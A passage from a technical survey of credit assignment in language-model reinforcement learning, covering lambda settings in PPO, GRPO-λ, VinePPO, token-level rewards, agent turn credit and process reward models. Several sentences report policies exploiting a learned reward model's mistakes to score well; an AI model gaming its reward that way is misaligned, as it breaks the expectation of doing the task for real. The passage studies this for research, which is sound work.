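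Hu and colleagues' 32B model scored 48.1 on AIME 2024, 92.2 on MATH500 (a set of 500 competition-style problems) and 55.5 on GPQA. DeepSeek's model trained from the same base had scored 47.0, 91.6 and 55.0, and Hu and colleagues say they needed only a tenth as many training steps. The result shows that PPO can work on long answers when the reward doesn't fade at all, but it doesn't isolate the effect of λ because the training data differed.

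The two results may be compatible. Yuan and colleagues found a λ below 1 useful when they trained the value function in advance. Hu and colleagues did not train theirs in advance, and its output layer started with random weights. With a λ of 1, the policy update uses the value function's predictions only as a baseline, so it is safer when those predictions are poor. But neither team tested both kinds of value function across the same range of λ values, so this explanation is a guess.

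### Matching lambda to the length of the response

A fixed λ also has very different effects on short and long responses. At 0.99, the first token of a 100-token response still gets more than a third of the final TD error, while the first token of an 8,000-token response gets practically none. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, therefore made the policy's λ depend on the number of tokens, L:

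λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

With α set to 0.05, λ is 0.96 for a 500-token response and 0.998 for a 10,000-token one. The weights on later TD errors add up to about αL, where L is the response length in tokens, so credit reaches back over roughly 5% of the response, whatever its length.

Yue and colleagues motivate this rule by noting that 0.95¹⁰⁰ is nearly zero. But with α at 0.05, the rule gives the final TD error a weight of about two billionths at the first token, and in responses shorter than 400 tokens it makes credit fade faster than a λ of 0.95 would. The rule therefore carries credit further back in long responses, but almost none of the final reward reaches their first tokens directly, so VAPO still relies on the value function there.

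"VAPO: Efficient and Reliable Reinforcement Learning for Advanced Reasoning Tasks" trained Qwen2.5-32B with seven changes to PPO, then repeated the training with one change removed at a time. The full method scored 60 on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, and three repetitions peaked at 60 to 61. Ordinary PPO scored 5, and DAPO, a variant of GRPO, scored 50.

| Change removed | Score |
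|---|---|
| Training the value function in advance | 11 |
| Separate lambdas | 33 |
| λ that depends on length | 45 |
| More room to raise the probability of unlikely tokens | 46 |
| Equal weight for tokens in short and long responses | 53 |
| Extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| Several responses per problem | 55 |
| None (full method) | 60 |

The quality of the value function at the start mattered most. Without its advance training, the model collapsed in the same way as with ordinary PPO, even with the other six changes in place. Removing the length rule lowered the score by 15 points, but we can't simply add these losses. All seven total 123 points, while the full method gained only 55 over ordinary PPO, so the changes must depend on one another.

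Later researchers kept the idea but chose settings that pass much more of the final reward to early tokens. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) uses the same formula with α at 0.4, so about 8% of the final TD error reaches the first token. In its experiments, a fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but performance on other problems then declined markedly. A λ of 1 avoided the decline but learned more slowly, and the length-based formula gave the best compromise. This pattern would be expected if the policy was learning from errors in the value function, though a decline on new problems can have other causes.

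*Le Critique* (2026) set λ to 0.999888 so that the first of 8,192 tokens would keep 40% of the final signal. It argues that researchers who compare only a few widely spaced values of λ can miss a narrow range just below 1 where the choice matters a great deal. DeepSeek-R1's developers, for instance, reported only λ values of 0.95 and 1 for long responses. *Limite 1B* (2026) set λ to 0.5^(1/L), where L is the response length, so that the first token would keep half the signal at any length. It used this setting for responses of up to 126,976 tokens. The model improved substantially within 59 updates, but its developers credit better initial training as well as the value function.

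The choices differ enormously in how much of the final TD error they pass directly to a response's first token:

| Setting for the policy | 500 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ of 0.95 | 8 × 10⁻¹² | practically 0 |
| Fixed λ of 0.99 | 0.007 | practically 0 |
| *VAPO*'s rule, α = 0.05 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| The same rule, α = 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| *Le Critique*'s fixed λ | 0.95 | 0.41 |
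| *Limite 1B*'s rule | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| λ of 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Trust the Critic More* goes to the other extreme and sets λ to 0. Every token except the last then learns only from changes in the value function's predictions, and the program can update the policy on some problems without checking the final answer at all. That is sensible only if the predictions are good, and Zhang notes that researchers still debate how good they are at the level of single tokens. (Developers can also estimate the value at a point by having the model finish the response from there many times, but this takes much more computation.)

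### Adding traces to GRPO

GRPO has no value function, so it has no changes in prediction to pass back. Parthasarathi and colleagues nevertheless tried to give it eligibility traces, in a method called GRPO-λ. They start by rearranging GAE. Instead of adding up the later TD errors for each token, one can take each TD error in turn and use it to update all the tokens so far, with less effect on older ones:

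Σₜ Aₜ ∇log π(yₜ) = Σₜ δₜ [∇log π(yₜ) + λ∇log π(yₜ₋₁) + λ²∇log π(yₜ₋₂) + …]

The part in brackets is the eligibility trace. The equation is Parthasarathi and colleagues' Theorem 1 with γ set to 1, and it is exact because both sides contain the same terms in a different order. But GRPO has no TD errors, so they replace δₜ with the group advantage, A, at every token.

This substitution changes what λ does. Ignoring clipping, the gradient of token k now appears once for its own position and once for each later one, with shrinking weights. In a response of T tokens, its total weight is

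A × (1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(T−k)) = A × (1 − λ^(T−k+1)) / (1 − λ).

The last token has a weight of A, while a token far from the end has a weight of nearly A/(1 − λ), or 100A if λ is 0.99. Tokens further from the reward get more credit because the formula counts the same score again at every later position. If the only TD error were at the end, as with the constant value function, the same trace would give the last tokens the most credit.

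Parthasarathi and colleagues also tested a simpler variant that multiplies each token's own loss by a weight. For token t, the weight is 1 + λ + … + λ^(t−1), which grows from 1 at the first token towards 100. This is a mirror image of the trace variant:

| Token in a 256-token response, λ = 0.99 | GRPO | Trace variant | Per-token-weight variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 92 | 1 |
| 128 | 1 | 73 | 72 |
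| 256 | 1 | 1 | 92 |

The paper's pseudocode matches this derivation. For the trace variant, it adds up the fading log-probabilities of earlier tokens and multiplies the sum by the group advantage at each position. For the other variant, it computes the growing weight directly, along with a limited adjustment for token probability.

The appendix, however, gives a different formula for the trace. Taken literally, this formula makes credit fade with a token's distance from the end of the sequence rather than its distance from the later position that updates it. In a full 256-token response, the trace variant's weights would then rise from 1 at the last token to about 38 a hundred tokens earlier, and fall to about 21 at the first token. Early tokens would still count for more than the last ones, but by much less than 92 to 1. The per-token-weight variant would still favour late tokens.

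#### How much did it help?

Parthasarathi and colleagues trained four models on each of four sets of mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks. These are the average percentages of correct answers for the trace variant:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO-λ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 33.4 | 34.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 33.5 | 36.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama, 3B | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 42.9 | 45.1 |

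The gain depended heavily on the training problems. For the 7B model, it was 4.5 points with one set and only 0.1 with another. Training responses were also short, limited to 256 tokens for the smaller models and 768 for the largest, so the results provide little evidence about responses of many thousands of tokens.

All the variants, including those that favoured late tokens, did better than GRPO on the training problems. The benchmark results were less consistent. With the ordinary fading trace, there are 16 comparisons between each variant and GRPO on the 1.5B models (two models, four training sets and two values of λ). The trace variant beat GRPO in 13 of them, and the per-token-weight variant did so in 7. When the researchers trained the distilled 1.5B model on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, plain GRPO beat every variant.

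The benchmarks therefore give some reason to prefer extra weight on early tokens. But the variant with the opposite weighting also learned better than GRPO in training, so some of GRPO-λ's gain probably came from what the two variants have in common.

GRPO-λ never gives a wrong answer an advantage below −0.1, and the paper lists this limit only for the new method. In a group with two correct answers out of eight, GRPO would give each wrong answer −0.58. Under the limit, the pushes on an opening that all eight answers share add up to 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.1, or about +2.9, whereas under GRPO they cancel. The model therefore learns mostly by reinforcing its correct answers, regardless of which tokens carry the most weight. None of the paper's benchmark tables includes GRPO with this limit and without traces, which would be the obvious way to separate the two effects.

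Both variants also increase the reward's weight relative to the drift penalty. In a 256-token response with λ at 0.99, the average token weight is about 64, while the penalty's coefficient stays at 0.04. Parthasarathi and colleagues found that their models drifted further from the starting model than GRPO's did, and suggest that this drift may have helped the models explore.

The developers of a language model choose how credit changes with distance from the end of a response, whereas experimenters have to discover how a rat's learning weakens with delay. Developers can let the final reward fade over a few dozen tokens, keep it constant over 100,000, or, as in GRPO-λ, give the earliest tokens the most credit. Distance alone doesn't require early tokens to receive less credit, although the quality of the value function limits which of these rules will work well.

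## Can credit be assigned to single tokens or turns, and does it help?

A training program needs more information than the final score to give the decisive step in a response more credit than the rest. PPO gets this information from a value function, whose predictions are often poor. Researchers have also tried using the reward model's internal signals, having the language model complete the same partial response many times, comparing the language model's probabilities before and after training, and using a stronger model as a teacher.

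### Splitting the score among the tokens

A reward model is usually a transformer, the same kind of neural network as a language model. Its last layer produces the score by taking a weighted average of information from all the tokens, using what are called attention weights. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) use these weights to divide the score among the response's tokens. They rescale the weights on the response to add up to 1, then give each token its share of the score as an immediate reward. The reward model already calculates the weights, so the method needs almost no extra computation.

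Suppose the 500-token answer scores 2 and the reward model puts a weight of 0.05 on token 180. If the program divides half the score among the tokens by weight and adds the other half to the last token, token 180 gets 0.5 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.05. The last token gets 1 plus its own share, and the rewards still add up to 2.

Splitting the score across tokens helps most when PPO is set so that later rewards count less toward earlier tokens. At a λ of 0.95, almost none of a reward at the end of the response reaches token 180 directly, but the 0.05 given at that token counts in full. With GRPO, splitting the score would change nothing, because every token's advantage depends only on the response's total reward.

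Extra rewards along the way can change what a model learns to do. If a developer paid a small bonus for every correct sum, the model could earn more by writing unnecessary sums. Potential-based shaping prevents this. The developer gives each point in a response a number, its potential Φ, and adds this reward at each step:

F = γΦ(after) − Φ(before)

When γ is 1, each potential in the middle of the response is added once and subtracted once, so the extra rewards add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). A step that raises the potential by 0.3 earns 0.3, but the model loses that reward if the potential later falls back. If all finished responses have the same potential, the extra rewards change the total reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best.

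Chan and colleagues use this theorem to argue that their method leaves the best policy unchanged. The theorem requires a potential fixed by the text so far, but theirs is the share of the final score assigned so far, which also depends on how the response ends. Their conclusion still holds because, when the program distributes part of the score across the response and gives the rest at the end, each response has the same total reward as before, and so each policy has the same average reward.

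The shares can add up to the correct total without being sensible. Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the whole score, and a mistake in an otherwise good answer earns a positive reward. Chan and colleagues still report faster and more stable training in three settings, including dialogue. The method doesn't work with the answer-checking programs common in newer training, because they have no attention weights.

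Zhang describes a method called SCAR that can assign negative shares of credit. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. SCAR treats each segment of a response as a player and averages how much adding it changes the score, over all possible orders of the segments. A segment that never changes the score gets no credit. The exact calculation requires a score for every combination of segments, or 1,024 scores for ten segments, so SCAR estimates the shares from a sample.

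### Finishing the response many times

Unlike a rat that has pressed a lever, a language model can be returned to any earlier point in its response by feeding it the text up to there. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses this to replace PPO's value function. At the start of each reasoning step, the model writes several new endings, and the fraction that reach the right answer is the estimated value of that point.

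Suppose 6 of 10 continuations succeed from just before a step and 2 of 10 succeed from just after it. The step's advantage is

A = 2/10 − 6/10 = −0.4

and every token in the step gets −0.4. The program uses the continuations only to estimate values and doesn't train on them.

The estimate is right on average with any number of continuations, but it is rough with only ten. In this example, chance alone would typically move the difference by about 0.2, and halving that error would take 40 continuations from each point.

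A correct step can also score −0.4, because the score measures how the step changed this model's chance of success. Suppose the model tries to solve the counting problem by calculating 100 × ½ × ⅘, which correctly gives 40. If it often makes mistakes with fractions, its success rate may fall from 60% to 20%, and training will then discourage a good method.

Generating continuations takes a lot of computation. If the 500-token answer has ten equal steps and the model writes ten continuations from the start of each step, it produces about 27,500 extra tokens, enough for 55 more complete answers.

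Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether this was worth doing on two open models, DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B. They trained both models on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Each method used 64 training responses per problem, and VinePPO generated its continuations in addition to these. They tuned PPO extensively and used the same settings for VinePPO, so the two methods differed only in how they estimated advantages.

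VinePPO scored higher than PPO, GRPO and the other methods in the comparison. Each round of training generally took longer, but VinePPO needed fewer rounds to match the other methods' best results, and matched them in as little as a third of the wall-clock time. Wall-clock time includes the time spent generating the continuations, which a comparison at equal numbers of training responses leaves out. At the same accuracy on the training problems, VinePPO also did better on new problems than other methods did.

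The experiments also suggest why GRPO can compete with PPO despite giving every token in a response the same credit. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's value function was barely better than chance at picking the most promising of several possible next steps. They also found that most steps hardly changed the model's chance of success, so a good method has to identify the few that do.

These were 2024 models with fairly short answers. If each step stays the same length, doubling the length of a response doubles both the number of steps and the average length of a continuation, so the procedure generates four times as many extra tokens. For a 23,000-token response, it would generate about 53 million. Zhang describes later methods that branch at fewer places, such as SPO, which estimates one advantage for each longer segment of reasoning.

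### Reading credit from the model's own probabilities

DPO compares how likely a whole response is under the current model and under the starting model. "From r to Q*" (2024) interprets the same comparison for each token. As Zhang explains it, the log ratio at a token reflects how well the response is likely to turn out after that token, so preference training produces token scores even though people judged only complete responses.

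The algebra is short. If training finds the best trade-off between the reward R and the drift penalty, each response ends up with the probability

P\*(y) = P_start(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now define the value of an unfinished response as

V = β log(average of e^(R/β) over the starting model's continuations).

To get a token's probability, divide the probability of the text that includes it by the probability of the text before it. Z cancels, which leaves

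β log(π\*(token) / π_start(token)) = V(after) − V(before).

So the token's score is the change in value it caused, much like a temporal-difference error. Suppose β is 1, and the starting model's chance of solving the counting problem rises from 25% to 90% when it adds back the multiples of 10 at token 180. The average of e^R rises from 1.43 to 2.55, so training should make that token about 1.8 times as likely, and its score is log 1.8, or about 0.58. A token that didn't change the model's chance of solving the problem would keep its probability and score zero.

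This is exact only for a perfectly trained model. A real model learns from a limited set of preference pairs, and DPO's loss depends only on the total score for each response, so very different token scores can fit the same pairs. Zhang calls this kind of credit "theoretically elegant but hard to extract". At least two methods use it to score an agent's turns. One, ITPO, performed about as well as separately trained value models in tests on tutoring and recommendations, with far less computation.

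### A teacher that scores every token

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response and a stronger teacher model evaluates every token of it. The teacher doesn't need to write anything. The program looks up the probability that the teacher would have given each of the student's tokens and calculates

rₜ = log(π_teacher(yₜ) / π_student(yₜ)).

Suppose the student reaches token 180 of the counting problem and has a 75% chance of stopping at the wrong answer, 30, while the teacher has a 2% chance of stopping there. If the student stops, that token gets a reward of log(0.02/0.75), or about −3.6. If it adds back the multiples of 10 instead, the token gets log(0.98/0.25), or about +1.4. The program doesn't have to wait for the final answer or estimate a value function.

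The distillation formula is the RLHF drift penalty with β set to 1 and the teacher in place of the starting model. It therefore pulls the student towards what a better model would do, rather than back towards what the student used to do. Instruction tuning trains a model on other people's text, whereas this kind of distillation corrects the student at the points its own mistakes have led it to.

A teacher's score measures how closely the student matches the teacher, not whether a token is useful. If the teacher gives "therefore" a higher probability than "so", a student that writes "so" loses reward even though the choice made no difference. The student also has no incentive to find solutions to which the teacher assigns a low probability. Distillation requires a better model to exist already, so it can't explain how the best models improve. Zhang mentions OPID, a method for agents that combines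 distillation with a reward for the outcome.

Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) argue in *LoRA Without Regret* that one reward per episode, or complete attempt at a task, carries very little information. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, those weights should have enough room for it.

In the counting problem, a reward can carry far less information than a demonstration. A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit, and an average of 0.81 bits if the model succeeds a quarter of the time, whether the answer is 500 tokens long or 23,000. A 500-token demonstration carries 76 bits if the model had given each token a probability of 0.9, since each token then carries 0.152 bits.

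Most of those 76 bits may concern wording, though, while the reward's single bit concerns whether the answer was right. The bit count limits how much a model can learn from each reward, but it doesn't measure how useful that information is. It does help explain what VinePPO gains from its extra computation, since each continuation provides at most one more bit about the outcome. Attention-based sharing samples no further outcomes and relies on what the reward model already learned from human comparisons.

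### When an agent takes dozens of turns

Zhang gives typical lengths for attempts at common benchmarks:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition problems (MATH) | 1 | 1,000–5,000 |
| AIME and similar competitions | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Simulated household tasks and shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
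| Repairing software (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Using a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

Another difficulty is restoring the environment. A program can rerun a maths solution from the middle using only the text, but to rerun a software repair from turn 40, it must also return every file and running program to its state at that time, which can take seconds or even minutes. If the agent has sent a message or used a live website, an exact repeat may be impossible.

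Many methods therefore try to work out each action's credit from the log afterwards. Zhang proves that a text log may not show even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent can click Save or Submit. Its choice depends on a screenshot, but the log records only text. It clicks each button half the time and always succeeds. Two different worlds would produce the same log:

| Screenshot | What the agent did | Other button, world 1 | Other button, world 2 |
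|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Save, success | Submit would fail | Submit would succeed |
| Green | Submit, success | Save would succeed | Save would fail |

In world 1, Save always works and Submit works half the time, so choosing Save over Submit raises the success rate by 50 percentage points, while in world 2 the same choice lowers it by 50 points. These logs can't show which world the agent is in, however much text they contain, so any credit a language model assigns from reading them is a guess.

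The proof shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often. It requires the agent to react to something missing from the log. When a model solves a maths problem, each token is drawn at random from probabilities that depend on the recorded text, so the issue mostly disappears. Feeding the text back may still not restore the model's exact internal state, so Zhang recommends repeating identical branches to see how much they vary. For agents, the most reliable solution is to restore the same state and try both actions.

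### Credit for turns and for the words in them

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train a value function that makes two kinds of prediction, one before each turn and one before each token. The program calculates advantages separately for the turns and the tokens, using the same formula as PPO, and then combines them:

A = turn's advantage + α × (token's advantage − average token advantage in that turn)

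The adjustments within a turn average to zero, so the turn's advantage sets the overall level of credit, and α sets how much individual tokens can differ from it.

In one example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, an agent had to look at a book under a desk lamp. It went to a desk, picked up a book, turned on the lamp and received a reward of 10.

| Turn | Turn's advantage | Word | Adjustment | Total |
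|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to desk 1 | 1.494 | | | |
| Pick up book 4 | 2.348 | take | +0.180 | 2.528 |
| | | from | −0.695 | 1.653 |
| Use desklamp 1 | 1.875 | desklamp | +0.421 | 2.296 |
| | | 1 | +0.441 | 2.316 |

VETTA gives the most credit to picking up the book. From the published settings, with γ and λ both at 0.95 for turns, we can calculate that the value function predicted about 7.3 before the first turn, 7.1 before the second and 8.1 before the third. Going to the desk therefore slightly lowered the expected reward. That turn still gets a positive advantage because the later turns went better than expected and λ passes some of their credit back.

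Credit here decays with each turn, regardless of how many tokens the agent writes. In a 50-turn task, about 0.7% of the last turn's TD error would reach the first turn directly.

The adjustments for single words are harder to interpret. VETTA sets γ and λ to 1 for tokens, so all the tokens in a turn share the same later reward, and subtracting the average over the turn removes it. Each token's adjustment is then the value function's average prediction during the turn minus its prediction just before that token. So "from" gets −0.695 because the prediction was already unusually high before the agent wrote it, not because "from" was a bad choice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers don't show what would have happened with a different token.

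The tests of VETTA used ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated shopping site, with two sizes of Qwen2.5. The table below shows the percentage of tasks completed. It includes GiGPO, a turn-level method without a value function. GiGPO finds turns that started from the same situation in different attempts and compares how those attempts turned out.

| Model and task | GRPO | GiGPO | VETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
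| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 72.8 | 86.1 | 91.9 |
| 1.5B, WebShop | 56.8 | 67.4 | 73.8 |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 77.6 | 90.2 | 95.5 |
| 7B, WebShop | 66.1 | 75.2 | 76.0 |

Both turn-level methods did much better than GRPO. VETTA led its closest competitor by about 6 points with the small model but only about 1 point with the larger one. With the larger model, a simpler method called Turn-PPO reached 94.3 on ALFWorld.

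On WebShop, Chen and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately with the small model. The full method scored 72.8. Giving credit only to whole turns, with a value function trained only for turns, scored 68.0, and adding the token advantages without first subtracting their average scored 55.0. Each number comes from one training run and one pass through 500 tasks, so a gap of 5 points could be partly luck.

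The value function doesn't need much compute. VETTA's value function uses only the first two of the language model's 28 layers, and it led to higher success on both tasks than a full copy of the model. On ALFWorld, the time spent on the value function fell from 152 to 20 seconds per training step, or from about 26% to 4% of the total.

#### Giving more weight to the action

An agent often writes a long passage of reasoning before a short command, so reasoning dominates the update when all tokens have equal weight. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model playing the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban used only about 4% of its tokens for moves. The researchers gave less weight to reasoning tokens and more to action tokens, especially those for which a frozen copy of the model made less certain predictions.

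This method improved PPO in every environment tested, without estimating any token's contribution or adding running time. The success rate rose from 26.2% to 37.5% on Sokoban with a 3B model and from 16.2% to 81.4% on Sudoku with a 0.5B model.

He and colleagues argue that the useful training signal is concentrated in the actions. They found that uncertainty about the action tokens correlated with mixed results on a task (0.54), while uncertainty about the reasoning tokens didn't. But the reasoning may determine the action. Once an agent has written that it should push the box left, the command "left" is almost certain, and the important choice was made earlier, in the reasoning. The results are good evidence for the new weights in these small models, but they don't show that the reasoning contributed little.

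### Have other teams confirmed the gains?

GiGPO is a useful test because two other teams have trained agents with it themselves. Chen and colleagues compared it with GRPO on Sokoban. When the only positive reward came for solving the puzzle, agents trained with GiGPO solved 63.8% of puzzles and those trained with GRPO solved 28.7%. When the agent was also rewarded for moving a box onto its target, GRPO did better, with 60.9% solved against 47.7% for GiGPO. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the two methods were within about 2 points of each other.

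Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, trained agents that type commands to find information and edit files. In seven of nine comparisons, GiGPO scored lower than GSPO, which gives every part of an attempt the same credit. This is probably because GiGPO needs different attempts to reach the same situation, and in a file system almost every situation is new.

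Su and Wen's own method, A³, avoids this problem by comparing attempts that used similarly structured commands, even if the file names differed. It beat GSPO in eight of the nine comparisons. Turn-level credit can therefore help on these tasks too, but the method has to find suitable attempts to compare. The tasks lasted at most six turns, so the results are weak evidence about agents that take a hundred.

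The comparisons that favour VETTA also have weaknesses. Chen and colleagues copied the GRPO and GiGPO results for ALFWorld and WebShop from the GiGPO paper instead of rerunning those methods. Their error bars come from testing one trained model three times, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The results also depended heavily on the choice of α. On WebShop, the small model scored 59.7 with α at 1, 65.7 at 2 and 73.8 at 3, and only the last beats GiGPO's 67.4. On ALFWorld, raising α from 1 to 3 lowered the score from 91.9 to 79.8.

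Such weaknesses are common. Zhang checked 42 papers on credit assignment and found that 40 compared their method with one that gives the whole attempt a single score, but only 19 fully matched the model, data and training budget. Ten repeated the training to see how much the results varied, including one of the 15 papers on reasoning. Half of the 42 reported no measure of uncertainty. The papers weren't a random sample, and Zhang's survey is a preprint by an independent researcher.

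Methods should be compared at equal computation because a developer could use the extra computation to generate more responses instead. For instance, the computation VinePPO uses for continuations could produce extra answers for GRPO's comparisons, which would also reduce the noise in GRPO's updates. Zhang found no paper that systematically tests which use of a fixed budget is better, and suspects that finer credit helps more as tasks get longer.

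## Does scoring each reasoning step work better than scoring the final answer?

Developers can also assign credit within a response by using a process reward model, which scores each intermediate step. An outcome reward model scores a solution as a whole, usually by whether its final answer is right. Here are three solutions to the counting problem, which asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. A 1 means the reasoning is correct up to and including that step.

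| | Sound solution | Forgetful solution | Lucky solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 50 multiples of 2: **1** | 50 multiples of 2: **1** | 50 multiples of 2: **1** |
| Step 2 | 20 multiples of 5: **1** | 20 multiples of 5: **1** | 10 multiples of 5: **0** |
| Step 3 | 50 + 20 − 10 = 60 to leave out: **1** | 50 + 20 = 70 to leave out: **0** | 50 + 10 = 60 to leave out: **0** |
| Step 4 | 100 − 60 = 40: **1** | 100 − 70 = 30: **0** | 100 − 60 = 40: **0** |
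| Outcome label | **1** | **0** | **1** |

The lucky solution makes two mistakes that cancel out, so it gets the same outcome label as the sound solution. It counts only 10 multiples of 5 when there are 20, and it doesn't account for the even ones, which were already counted. The forgetful solution gets an outcome label of 0 even though its first two steps are correct.

Language models sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give an example, chosen for its bad reasoning, about a man who uses six face masks a day. Asked how many he uses every two days, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two, and correctly answered 12.

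A trained reward model outputs probabilities instead of ones and zeros. An outcome reward model gives the whole solution a single score, while a process reward model scores each step, so developers have to combine the step scores to compare solutions. Some multiply them and others take the lowest. Multiplying slightly penalises long solutions. If every step scores 0.98, a four-step solution gets 0.92 and a ten-step solution gets 0.82.

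### Choosing a solution or training the policy

Developers use these scores both to select solutions and to train the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N solutions to a problem and a program picks the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. In reinforcement learning, the scores are rewards, and the policy gradually learns to write solutions that score well, including some that do so only because of the reward model's mistakes. A reward model may therefore be good at choosing among solutions and still be a poor training signal.

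Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested both uses on the school word problems in GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained the outcome reward model on whether each solution's final answer was right. For the process reward model, people marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels.

The reinforcement learning used expert iteration, in which a program selects good solutions and the policy learns to imitate them. The table shows error rates in percent for policies that first learned from human-written solutions. The last column is the share of correct final answers whose reasoning had at least one wrong step.

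| What selected the solutions for training | Wrong answer, one attempt | Wrong answer, best of 96 | Wrong step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 41.1 | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Check of the final answer | 35.0 | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| Outcome reward model | 31.2 | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Process reward model | 34.4 | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The process reward model chose among the 96 solutions in the first and last rows, and the outcome reward model chose in the other two. When the outcome reward model chose for the untrained policy, the error rates were 14.8 and 4.4. So step labels gave at most a small advantage in choosing solutions, and none in training. The differences in the last column are too small to interpret because the human raters often disagreed about which steps were wrong.

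The outcome reward model seems to have done so well because it learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on just 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the final answer.

However, training with a plain answer check can leave many wrong steps in the model's reasoning. When the policy started from a few examples in its prompt, without training on human solutions, 12.4% of correct answers contained a wrong step after training with the answer check. Training with the outcome reward model reduced this to 5.5%.

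#### OpenAI's 800,000 step labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more labels and used harder problems. They had people mark steps in solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. Their data set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To make the labels more useful, the researchers mostly showed people solutions that their current process reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer.

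The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH when choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting, which takes the most common final answer. On 234 newer exam and competition questions, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

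The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed. To reduce human labour, they used the large process reward model to label the training data for smaller models. Models trained on step labels did better at every data set size tested. Outcome labels that counted lucky solutions (those that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning) as wrong also did better than labels based only on the final answer, so some of the advantage of step labels came from recognising these solutions.

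Lightman and colleagues attribute the rest to credit assignment. For a correct solution, both kinds of label indicate that every step is correct. For a wrong solution of ten steps, the step labels also show where the first mistake is, which provides at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, extra bits of information. This matters most on hard problems, where nearly every solution fails and another outcome label of 0 provides little information.

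But the policy was never trained with these scores, so the 78.2% is evidence only about selecting among solutions. Even selection can exploit a reward model's errors. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model did slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, because there were more chances to find a wrong one that it scored highly. The process reward model didn't have this problem.

#### Labels without people

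In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) labelled steps using sampled continuations instead of human labellers. VinePPO later used similar continuations to estimate credit. A model continued each partial solution to an answer eight times, and they labelled the latest step good if at least one continuation reached the right answer. This gave step labels for about 170,000 GSM8K solutions and 270,000 MATH solutions.

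The researchers tested both uses. In choosing among 256 solutions to MATH problems, the process reward model beat the outcome reward model by 1.7 to 4.1 points, depending on which model had written the solutions. They also trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, using either a score at the end of each step or a single score at the end. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Model and test | Before | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
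|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2, MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral, MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

Step scores helped in all four cases, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. But the single score came from a learned model, even though the training problems had known answers. The comparison did not include what has since become the usual method, PPO with a program that checks those answers. Each text was also limited to 512 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

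### Why DeepSeek stopped using step scores

According to the RLHF Book's *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling*, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 soon led the whole industry to prioritize models trained on answers that a program can check. The book's list of common practices in early 2025 reasoning models includes small extra rewards for format, language and length, but none for correct steps.

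*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes process reward models in its section on unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because labels from models may be unreliable and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, a policy trained on a learned step scorer will exploit the scorer's mistakes, so developers have to keep retraining the scorer, which takes computation and complicates training.

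DeepSeek still found process reward models good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but it judged their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning small compared with the extra computation. It cautioned that its failure didn't show that the approach can't work. It reported no scores for these attempts, so others can't judge how close they came to succeeding. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned from rule-based rewards without human-written reasoning, solved 77.9% of AIME problems in one attempt. Strong results evidently don't require step scores, although step scores might have produced the same results sooner.

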